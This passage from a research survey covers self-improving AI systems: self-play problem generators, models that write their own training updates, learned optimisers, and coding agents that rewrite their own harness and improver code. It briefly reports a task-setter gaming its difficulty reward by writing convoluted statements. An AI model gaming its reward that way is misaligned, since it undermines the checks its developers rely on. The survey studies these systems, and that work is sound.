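Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the code executor. They made two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver, and trained them in turn. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

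r = 1 − 2·|p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The formula gives 0.5 at p = 0.25, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1, though p can't actually be 0 because some answer is always the most common.

After a few steps of this training, the challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps the questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree, then trains the solver to give the majority answer.

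Absolute Zero's reward depends on how often the solver is right, while R-Zero's depends on how often the solver's answers agree with each other. Suppose that in ten attempts at a question, the solver gives the right answer four times, the same wrong answer five times and another wrong answer once. Under R-Zero, the question earns the full reward before any penalty, and training then makes the solver more likely to repeat the wrong answer it gave five times.

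The table follows Qwen3-4B-Base through four rounds. Huang and colleagues estimated how many labels were correct by comparing samples of them with answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on mathematics tests | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Change from the previous round | | +5.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
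| Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | | 79% | 69% | 63% | |
| Correct labels, according to Gemini | | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Average when one model plays both roles | 42.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the fourth undid much of it. Smaller models peaked earlier. The questions seem to have become harder, since the solver from round 1 answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. But the base model scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the same sets, a less steady trend, and each set had only 200 questions.

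Harder questions make the majority vote less reliable, but wrong labels alone don't explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began getting worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases.

### Choosing the data inside the loop

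Researchers supplied STaR's problems, and AlphaZero's network always played the same game. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a weight update can change the problems, so the trained weights now contain part of what Luo and colleagues call c, the choice of experience.

The designers still set the task-setter's reward, the tests that a problem must pass and the training rule. R-Zero's challenger can get better at finding questions that split the solver's votes, but it can't replace that goal if split votes turn out to be a poor sign of a useful question. Researchers make such changes. *CompassPlay* (2026), for example, replaces the usual difficulty reward with one based on where the proposed tasks move the solver.

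The choice of data can also adapt without any training of the task-setter. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, start from the usual training goal for a challenger, which is to earn a high reward r(x) without moving far from its original distribution of tasks, π₀(x). The best possible distribution for the current solver is

q(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where β sets the cost of moving away. If β is 0.5, a task with reward 1 gains a factor of about 7.4 over an equally common task with reward 0.

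The system approximates this distribution with a frozen language model that keeps rewriting tasks. The solver attempts each new version, and the system always accepts it if its reward is higher, or 37% of the time if its reward is lower by 0.5. The system reached accuracy comparable to R-Zero's in 52% to 61% less time, although R-Zero used larger pools of questions in two of the three comparisons. Much of the benefit of a trained challenger may therefore come from matching problems to the current solver, which a frozen model and a selection rule can also do.

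### Early and late task-setters

No one appears to have trained matched solvers on problems from an early and a late version of the same task-setter, but several experiments come close.

Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with a version that used an untrained challenger. The 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 45.0 with the untrained challenger and 49.9 with the trained one (they report 49.1 elsewhere for the same model). For an 8-billion-parameter solver, the averages were 52.1 and 53.7. Training the challenger helped, but that training also followed the solver's progress, so the comparison doesn't show whether a later challenger would teach a new solver better.

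In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a task-setter reads a mathematical statement in Lean that the solver has not yet proved and writes a related but easier one. The paper includes what amounts to a fixed-improver control, in which the task-setter is frozen. The solver did better with the frozen task-setter than with no extra problems, but worse than with one that kept learning. The solver soon mastered the problems the frozen task-setter could write, and the supply of useful ones shrank.

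The closest test of teaching itself is by Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They collected mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, then made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes sets of 64 questions with answers, and a student trains on each set for ten steps. The reward for a set is

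accuracy of the trained student − accuracy of the student before training,

measured on a sample of the hard problems. If the student solves one of 64 problems before training and four afterwards, the reward is 3/64, or about 0.05. The teacher never sees the hard problems. After each trial the student returns to its earlier state, unless the teacher's recent average reward has passed a threshold, in which case the best student becomes the new starting point.

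Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the original model on the hard problems together with the question sets that had led to these promotions. Training on the hard problems alone had barely helped. Adding the teacher's questions raised the success rate on the hard problems from the MATH dataset about fourfold for a single attempt and twofold for 32 attempts. The untrained model could already write some useful questions, but it became reliable only after training as a teacher. This is good evidence that a model can learn to teach, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a later teacher, because the question sets came from several stages of training and had already proved useful to a student.

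*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) reports a matched comparison for models that supply answers, which is missing for models that set problems. Two students started from the same base model and trained on unfiltered answers to the same problems. One learned from the base model's answers and the other from those of a version with 300 rounds of self-training. The second student scored 24 points higher on a mathematics test, or 17 points higher when both teachers used the same amount of randomness in sampling. The later model was a better teacher mainly in the sense that it gave its student better answers to copy.

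A stronger model does not necessarily set better problems. In *RSIMed* (2026), a study of medical questions, the untrained student gave a mix of right and wrong answers more often on a model's own tasks than on tasks written by the much stronger GPT-5.5. GRPO needs such a mix to learn from a task, so a task-setter's usefulness depends on the solver it teaches.

### Why the loops stall

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance improves quickly, then collapses after a few rounds because the task-setter drifts towards trivial or unsolvable problems. Bailey and colleagues studied this drift over a much longer run of 200 rounds on 3,323 Lean statements. They made the solver, the task-setter and a judge called the Guide from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The task-setter's reward is a difficulty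 score, much like Absolute Zero's, multiplied by the Guide's score for how relevant and clearly stated the problem is.

Without the Guide, the task-setter learned to satisfy the difficulty score by writing convoluted statements. Over 80% of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the original statements, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver had more problems to train on but proved fewer of the original statements. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that the share proved would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This difference of 1.6 points is small but probably real, since it exceeds the 1.1 points below which they treat differences with caution.

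The unsolved statements mattered more. Without them or the Guide, the task-setter produced many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original statements, so difficulty alone was a poor indicator of what the solver needed to learn.

The solver can also cause the stall. With one common training method, its proofs became so uniform that it solved most problems either every time or never. The task-setter got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the problems R-Zero generates also stop diversifying early in training, although standard measures based on wording do not detect this.

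Researchers have tried several kinds of outside grounding. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the gate that decides which problems enter the training data from the rewards given on those problems. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. None of the rewards kept training stable without the gate. They also found that giving the task-setter access to correct answers can speed up a collapse if the solver is still rewarded only for agreeing with itself, because the cleaner problems lead it more quickly to answers that are consistent but wrong.

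A checker can keep the answers correct, but it doesn't show how long a model can keep improving by training on its own problems. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), language models wrote small programs that simulate causes and effects, such as a drug that activates a protein that shrinks a tumour. Running a program gives the correct answer to questions such as how large the tumour would have been without the drug. A model improved at causal reasoning by training on simulators it had written itself, which Astorga and colleagues call "one-step bootstrapping". The result covers only that one step, and doesn't show that the improved model would write more useful simulators for another round.

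Majority votes provide no such check. Deng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, their loop brings the accuracy of a model's single answers closer to that of its original majority vote. The proof does not guarantee answers that the original model could not produce.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues liken Absolute Zero to AlphaZero because both learn without human supervision. But AlphaZero's network started with random weights, whereas Absolute Zero's language models had already trained on large amounts of human text, including mathematics and code. "Zero data" means that people add no problems or answers during the loop. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes zero-data self-play as starting from only a base model.

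The task-setter relies on that earlier training from the first problem it writes. R-Zero prompts it for a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and a network with random weights could not interpret that prompt. Sundaram and colleagues deliberately use what the model learned in its earlier training. In their example, a model that fails a hard calculus problem may still have learned enough to write easy exercises on the chain rule.

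The gains also depend on the starting model. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a coding model with 3 billion parameters, about 10 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion, but only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this improvement may come from making knowledge already in the model easier to use.

AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, is therefore a closer counterpart than AlphaZero. The gains are still real despite this objection, since the models had the same pretraining before and after the loop, but they don't show how far a loop could go without human text to start from. AlphaZero showed that, given the rules, self-play could supply all the skill needed for superhuman play. Bailey and colleagues cite one project nearer to AlphaZero's conditions, a 2024 system by Poesia and colleagues that builds up mathematics from axioms alone.

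### Teaching, procedure and rate with a learned task-setter

Solvers have usually improved more with a trained task-setter than with an untrained one, but it is unknown whether the task-setter keeps getting better at this from round to round. Testing this only on weak solvers could be misleading, because a task-setter that has adapted to a strong solver may write problems that a weak one never solves. The test would need matched solvers at several skill levels.

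The loop does change how it chooses data, which is part of its own procedure. Sundaram and colleagues' system goes furthest, because it rewards the teacher for a measured improvement in another learner. If the teacher counts as part of the procedure, training it improves the procedure in Luo and colleagues' sense wherever its questions teach fresh students better than the untrained teacher's questions do. However, the rule that updates the teacher is the same at step 200 as at step 1, so the improver in the narrow sense has not improved.

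The gain per round shrinks in both of the longer records. R-Zero's gains fell from 5.5 points to less than one and then turned negative. The loop by Bailey and colleagues kept improving for far longer. After about 6.3 million generated outputs, its 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts per statement, but the fitted curve levels off with about a third of the statements unproved. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a Guide that also learns, because a solver benefits from different problems as it improves.

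## A language model that writes its own training updates

Absolute Zero and R-Zero train a model to write problems, but the developers write the code that turns the answers into an update. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write the update itself. Given new material, such as a passage of text, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains text to train on or training settings such as the learning rate. A program trains a copy of the model using the self-edit and tests the copy. The self-edits that helped then serve as examples for training the model to write better ones.

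SEAL applies expert iteration to the skill of producing updates. Its reward, unlike AlphaGo Zero's training loss, directly measures how well a learner does after training on the model's output.

### Two nested loops

In SEAL's experiment with passages, training works as follows:

```
for each outer round:
    for each of 50 passages:
        the model writes 5 self-edits
        for each self-edit:
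            repeat 3 times with different random seeds:    (inner loop)
                copy the model
                train the copy on the passage and self-edit
                score the copy on questions, passage hidden
            average the 3 scores
        keep the self-edit with the highest average
    train the model to write the 50 kept self-edits        (outer loop)
```

The inner loop applies an update to a copy of the model, and the outer loop trains the model to write better updates. The program discards each copy after scoring it, so only the outer training carries over to the next round. In expert iteration terms, the apprentice is the model writing one self-edit, and the expert is the model writing five and keeping the best after testing them all. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and a similar method for the outer loop, but training was unstable, so they used the filtering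 rule of ReST-EM.

A self-edit's effect depends on the weights of the model that trains on it. A list of facts may help one version of a model and do nothing for a later version that has already learned them. Zweiger and colleagues therefore use the current model to generate and score new self-edits in every round, whereas the Hex player could keep training on positions that earlier experts had labelled.

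### Absorbing facts from passages

The first experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer questions about a passage it had trained on but could no longer see. The passages came from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. To write a self-edit, the model was prompted to list implications of the passage. For a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the self-edit might add that work began in about 1924. The test used 200 new passages with 974 questions.

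| Text used to train the copy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and self-edits from before outer training | 39.7% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and self-edits from after two outer rounds | 47.0% |

Outer training added 7.3 percentage points and brought the small model level with the much larger GPT-4.1. SEAL's 0.7-point lead amounts to about seven questions. For another test, in which one model trained on all 200 passages together, the first version of the paper reported 43.8% with SEAL's text and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's. The revised version puts GPT-4.1 ahead, 59.4% to 58.2%, according to SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025).

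The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the outer training did:

| Instruction for the self-edit | Before outer training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
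| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking for a "long" list helped more than two rounds of outer training with the original instruction. In an example from Zweiger and colleagues, the self-edits become more detailed with each round, so outer training may have helped partly by teaching the model to write more. That can't be the whole effect, because outer training also added 7.1 points when the instruction already asked for a very long list.

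GPT-4.1 received only the first instruction. When prompted to rewrite the passage, the small model beat GPT-4.1's score before any outer training, so the comparison depends heavily on the prompt.

### Choosing settings for puzzles

The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here the self-edit contains settings instead of prose. The model chooses how to make extra examples from the given ones, such as by rotating or resizing the grids. It also sets the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and decides whether the loss covers all the text or only the answers.

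Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. The model wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles, and one outer round reinforced those that led to a correct answer. They tested it on eight new puzzles, with five self-edits for each. Before outer training, 8 of the 40 self-edits (20%) led to a correct answer, compared with 29 of 40 (72.5%) afterwards. Without any training on the examples, the model solved none of the puzzles.

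The jump is large, but the researchers chose puzzles that this model could solve with good settings, and it solved all eight with one hand-tuned configuration. The outer loop could therefore succeed by learning one configuration that usually works, without learning to fit the settings to each puzzle.

### Whether the writer or the learner improved

These before-and-after comparisons do not use matched learners. The same weights write the self-edit and then train on it, so outer training changes the writer and the learner together. Let J(i, j) be the accuracy when the model from round i writes the self-edits and the model from round j trains on them. The gain on SQuAD is

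J(2, 2) − J(0, 0) = [J(2, 0) − J(0, 0)] + [J(2, 2) − J(2, 0)] = 7.3 points.

The first bracket measures procedure improvement, because the same original model learns from both the old and the new self-edits. The second measures the change in the learner. If J(2, 0) were 45%, better self-edits would account for 5.3 points and a changed learner for the other 2. For instance, outer training on 50 lists of implications could make the weights easier to train on such lists.

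Better self-edits probably account for most of the gain. With the original model as the learner, changing the instruction to ask for a long list raised accuracy by 9.6 points, and using GPT-4.1's text raised it by 6.6, so changes in the text alone can have effects this large. In the ARC experiment, outer training used only lists of settings, which are unlikely to have made the model much better at the puzzles.

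Measuring J(2, 0) would require only the trained model's self-edits and a copy of the original model, with no new outer training. Zweiger and colleagues note that SEAL could use separate teacher and student models, and this test would fit naturally into that setup. Co-author Jyo Pari told VentureBeat that the team had not tested whether the ability transfers to entirely new domains or other model architectures.

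### Forgetting and cost

SEAL's main experiments apply each self-edit to a fresh copy of the model, but a model that kept learning would have to apply them one after another. Zweiger and colleagues simulated this by updating the model on a series of passages and retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. The outer reward does not discourage this forgetting, because it scores each self-edit only on questions about its own passage.

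The reward also takes a lot of compute. Checking a mathematical answer against a key is almost instant, but scoring a self-edit means training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One outer round on SQuAD requires 750 of these runs, or about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The reported SQuAD results cover two outer rounds and the ARC results only one.

Every passage also needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is still in its context. The model would then supply part of its own evaluator, as self-rewarding models do.

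### Longer runs and other successors

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran the outer loop for four updates, longer than in SEAL. Each round started from the previous round's model, so, as in SEAL's second round, an improved model wrote the self-edits used to train the next one.

They also let the model write the instruction for its self-edits and choose the main training settings. In one version, they showed the model an archive of the two best and two worst instructions so far. The archive initially held instructions from SEAL. The table gives accuracy on 200 test passages. Most margins of error are about three points.

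| Outer updates | SEAL's "implications" instruction | SEAL's "rewrite" instruction | Model's own instruction | Model's own instruction, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

No version kept improving. The version that used the best human-written instruction did worse after every update, even though each update reinforced the self-edits that had scored highest. Cheong and colleagues found that the rewrites became shorter and suggest that training favoured safe, compressed versions that left out facts. The learner may also have deteriorated, since it again shared its weights with the writer.

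The version with the archive began badly because the model chose a learning rate high enough to damage the copy. The archive recorded similar failures during training, and the next proposals avoided them. But none of the model's instructions displaced the two best human-written ones in the archive, and by the last rounds its proposals were almost identical.

These results do not directly contradict SEAL's. Cheong and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3-8B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and kept SEAL's settings for the fixed instructions. They also left the original passage out of the training text so that only the self-edit could help, which may have made training less stable.

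*AutoMaster* (2026) describes a design that separates the writer's effect from the learner's. An agent revises a teacher's written skills and selects the teacher's demonstrations. Every round trains a student from the same starting weights, so differences between students reflect the training sets. However, the teacher improves through changes to its written skills, whereas SEAL uses weight updates.

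Two other successors address SEAL's limits while keeping a fixed rule for training the model that makes the choices. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) store new knowledge in added parameters to reduce forgetting. They then generate many candidate self-edits, which they call dreams, and select those worth a full training run using a score that takes little compute. The reward is still 1 if the trained copy improves and 0 otherwise, and ReST-EM still trains the model that writes the self-edits.

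Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, trained a policy to decide whether a query calls for an update and, if so, which of five methods to use. Always using the SEAL method raised accuracy on questions about passages from 4% to 47%, but lowered it from 53% to 16% in mathematics and from 25% to 1% in programming. The trained policy raised overall accuracy from 26% to 51%, on a test designed to contain mostly queries that some update could help with. During use, the system collects adapters, small sets of extra weights that it can reload later, but the base model stays frozen and the policy that manages the adapters does not keep learning.

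### Where SEAL falls between the definitions

SEAL satisfies a broad definition of self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires an automated loop in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. The definition allows outside evaluators and does not require the loop to change its own rules.

SEAL is harder to classify under Luo and colleagues' definitions. A self-edit is part of the learning procedure because it supplies the training data and, for ARC, the update's settings. If the model counts as an improver that devises a procedure for each new passage, SEAL could satisfy R1, because outer training on its own successful self-edits may help it devise better ones. The control would again compare J(2, 0) with J(0, 0). But one could also say that the model only supplies a missing part of a procedure the designers fixed. This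 reading fits the passages better than the ARC puzzles, where the model also sets the learning rate.

R2 requires more, because the writer must use what it has learned to become a better writer. It does so indirectly when it supplies the self-edits for the next outer round. To test whether this helps, researchers could train two copies of the round 1 model, one on self-edits selected from its own output and the other on self-edits selected from the original model's. They could then compare how well the two resulting writers teach the same learner, but nobody appears to have run this experiment.

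Even a positive result would leave the outer rule unchanged. On SQuAD, Zweiger and colleagues set the program to keep one self-edit out of five and train on the kept ones for two passes at a learning rate of 0.0003. The model's self-edits never change these settings. *ReVi* (2026), a system for making recap videos, does revise the policy that guides its improvements, and it uses the accepted version to guide later revisions.

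### Teaching, procedure and rate for self-edits

After one or two outer rounds, SEAL's model probably writes better training updates than the original did. The evidence is more direct than in Go, because the score measures learning from the model's output, but it still doesn't compare the two models' updates on the same learner. In the longer runs by Cheong and colleagues, it is unclear whether later versions of the model wrote better or worse updates.

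The loop changes part of its own learning procedure. Outer training changes the text that the inner loop trains on and, for ARC, the size and number of the inner loop's updates. It does not change the rule by which the model learns to write those updates.

The gain per round shrinks in the few available records. Averaged over SEAL's five instructions, the first outer round added 5.0 points and the second 1.9, with about the same compute. With the "implications" instruction, the runs by Cheong and colleagues gained 6.0 points in the first round and only 1.1 over the next three. Pari told VentureBeat that early gains from so few steps gave hope of more improvement with more compute. More compute may help larger models, which Pari said write more useful self-edits, but repeating the same outer loop has so far produced diminishing gains.

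## Systems that change the learning rule or the agent that revises it

AlphaGo Zero turns its games into updates using a formula that people wrote and that training never changes. SEAL's model selects the material for its own updates, but the rule that trains it to select is fixed. Other systems learn the update formula itself or edit the program that proposes the next revision. Researchers have run controls on several of these other systems that nobody has yet run on self-play.

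### A learned update rule

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) built DiscoRL at Google DeepMind to discover a reinforcement learning rule from experience. It has two levels.

At the lower level, a large population of agents learns to play different games. Each agent's network outputs a policy and a set of predictions with no predefined meaning. All the agents share a second network, the meta-network, which takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents follow a random learning rule.

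At the upper level, a program estimates how well the agents perform after their updates, and how a small change in the meta-network would have affected that performance. It then changes the meta-network in the direction that helps. Let θ be an agent's weights, η the meta-network's weights, U the update and J the agent's performance. In simplified form, one step at each level is

θ′ = U(θ; η), then η′ = η + β · dJ(θ′)/dη,

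where β sets the size of the upper step.

Suppose an agent has a single weight that starts at 0, the learning rule adds η to it, and performance is −(θ′ − 3)², which is best when the weight is 3. If η is 1, one update moves the weight to 1, where performance is −4. The derivative of performance with respect to η is 4, so a step size of β = 0.1 changes the rule to η′ = 1.4. A fresh agent starting from 0 now reaches −2.56 after one update. The same starting agent learns more in the same number of steps, which Luo and colleagues call procedure improvement.

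Oh and colleagues discovered one learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They froze it and used it to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games that were not used in discovery. They then added these collections to the discovery set to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were new to both. They report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it worked in unseen games with very different observations and actions. Discovery on more games and more varied games produced better rules.

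An outside test at a much smaller scale gave mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) repeated the discovery procedure on 16 games generated by random neural networks, then froze each rule and trained fresh agents with it. The table gives the average scores of five agents per game after 4 million steps. DQN is a standard human-designed algorithm.

| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
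|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The first two columns of scores compare matched learners. In all six games, beginners learned better with Gaspard's rule after it was trained than before, though individual agents varied widely. Disco103 beat DQN in only two games, both Atari. This doesn't refute the results of Oh and colleagues, because Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen. Discovery also needs far more computing than Gaspard had. Gaspard reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

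DiscoRL changes the rule for turning experience into updates, which AlphaGo Zero's loop cannot do. But DiscoRL's method for finding learning rules is the same at the end of discovery as at the start, so discovering a better rule for games does not improve that method.

### Optimisers that train one another

An optimiser can close this gap because training an optimiser itself requires an optimiser. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual hand-designed formula for updating weights with a neural network. They trained this learned optimiser on about 6,000 small machine learning tasks, using Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser. They then used the trained optimiser in place of Adam to train new learned optimisers from scratch. It did about as well as Adam with a tuned step size, although none of its training tasks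 resembled this one. The new optimisers got worse after 10,000 steps, the length of the original optimiser's training tasks.

Metz and colleagues compare this result to the first time a compiler can compile itself. Yudkowsky objected that an optimising compiler gains nothing from compiling itself a second time. A learned optimiser could avoid this limit, because the better optimiser it trains can take over the training.

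The next experiment let this happen. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), ten optimisers with random weights trained one another, with no hand-designed optimiser involved. The system had three layers:

1. A learned optimiser trains an ordinary model, such as an image classifier.
2. Another learned optimiser from the population updates the first one so that it trains such models better.
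3. About every three hours, a program compares two optimisers on 100 tasks. It keeps the better one's weights, along with the optimiser that has been training it. Half the time, it then assigns a different trainer at random.

At first the optimisers learned slowly or failed. After several days they matched Adam with one step size for all tasks, and their own training sped up. By the end of the ten-day run, on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam with a step size tuned separately for each task. That comparison covers only the kinds of task they had trained on.

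In this system, the optimisers being improved also do the improving. But training should speed up when working optimisers replace random ones, so the speed-up doesn't show that the feedback would continue once the optimisers were good. Metz and colleagues did not run a control in which early optimisers kept training the others, or measure how quickly Adam would have trained the same population.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

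A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that manages the model's prompts, tools and memory. An agent that can write software can edit its own harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system on this idea in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system replaces the Gödel machine's requirement of proof with tests on programming benchmarks.

The system begins with one simple agent in an archive. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. One useful change let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it. Another made the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best result.

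A fixed formula picks the parents. An agent with benchmark score α and n working offspring gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5. Once it has four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1, slightly below the 0.12 of an agent that solves 30% and has no offspring. The search therefore returns to weaker agents that might produce better ones.

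Zhang and colleagues ran the control missing from the work on learned optimisers. In one version of their system, the original agent wrote every modification, so the agents in the archive could improve but the agent modifying them could not.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
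| Self-modification without the archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the modifying agent fixed, the search still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Improving the modifier added the other 11 and 10. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point gap there is probably not due to chance. The archive mattered more than the self-modification, since an agent that could rewrite itself but always had to build on its latest version made almost no progress.

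The share of offspring that could still edit code is a more direct measure of the modifiers. In the SWE-bench runs, this share was 51.3% for the full system and 32.5% with the modifier fixed. It was also 32.5% without the archive, so self-modification alone did not raise it.

### An editable improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the coincidence that its test and its method of self-improvement both require programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code. The parent also follows fixed instructions for how to look for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code.

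In tests, the system predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers and designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward to train the robot to raise its torso as high as possible. The best way to do this is to jump, which a reward for walking does not teach.

In the fixed-improver control, the initial meta agent made every change. Each figure below is the median test score of five runs of 100 iterations, with its 95% interval.

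| Task | Starting agent | Meta agent fixed | Meta agent editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Paper decisions | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) |

The robot result is more informative than the result on papers. The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the gain there came from learning the format. Human design could also replace most of what the editable meta agent learned. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions to each task by hand, it scored 0.348 on the robot task and 0.590 on papers, not significantly below the editable system.

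A second experiment tested the meta agents on grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, a task they had never worked on. Zhang and colleagues froze a meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how far the best one improved on the starting agent's test score. They call this measure improvement@k, here with k = 50. All the starting agents scored about zero.

| Taken from the earlier runs | Median improvement after 50 attempts |
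|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is close to the R1 comparison of an improver with and without what it has learned. Unlike SEAL's experiments, it also separates the improver from the thing improved. The meta agents had added tools for tracking scores across versions and a memory for conclusions. According to one entry, version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and should be combined with the more balanced version 64. As before, some of the improvement came from fixing the format of the answers.

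*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) isolates the value of such records more closely. After one round of optimising a harness, the researchers continued from the same harness with two copies of the improver. One had a record of past edits, with the reason for each, the predicted effect and the measured effect, and the other had no record. Across ten pairs of runs on programming tasks, the record raised the final score by an average of 2.36 points, and it helped in nine of the ten (p = 0.003). The copy with the record also kept adding to it, so the gain comes partly from better note-taking during the new run. In other experiments, a list of the problems without the edits and their results sometimes did worse than no record.

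### The ignition test

A better research agent may also be better at discovering research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with a system called AIDE².

AIDE² has an inner agent that optimises code for machine learning and similar tasks, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's program. The system accepts a rewrite only if, with the same budget, the new agent gets a higher grade on data hidden from it. In an eight-day run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

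The engineers' agent was the outer agent throughout that run, so the system was a fixed improver finding better agents, even though each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next. The ignition test put a discovered agent in the outer role. Both arms started from the same inner agent, the best found in the first 50 steps. That agent also did the rewriting in one arm, while the engineers' agent did it in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

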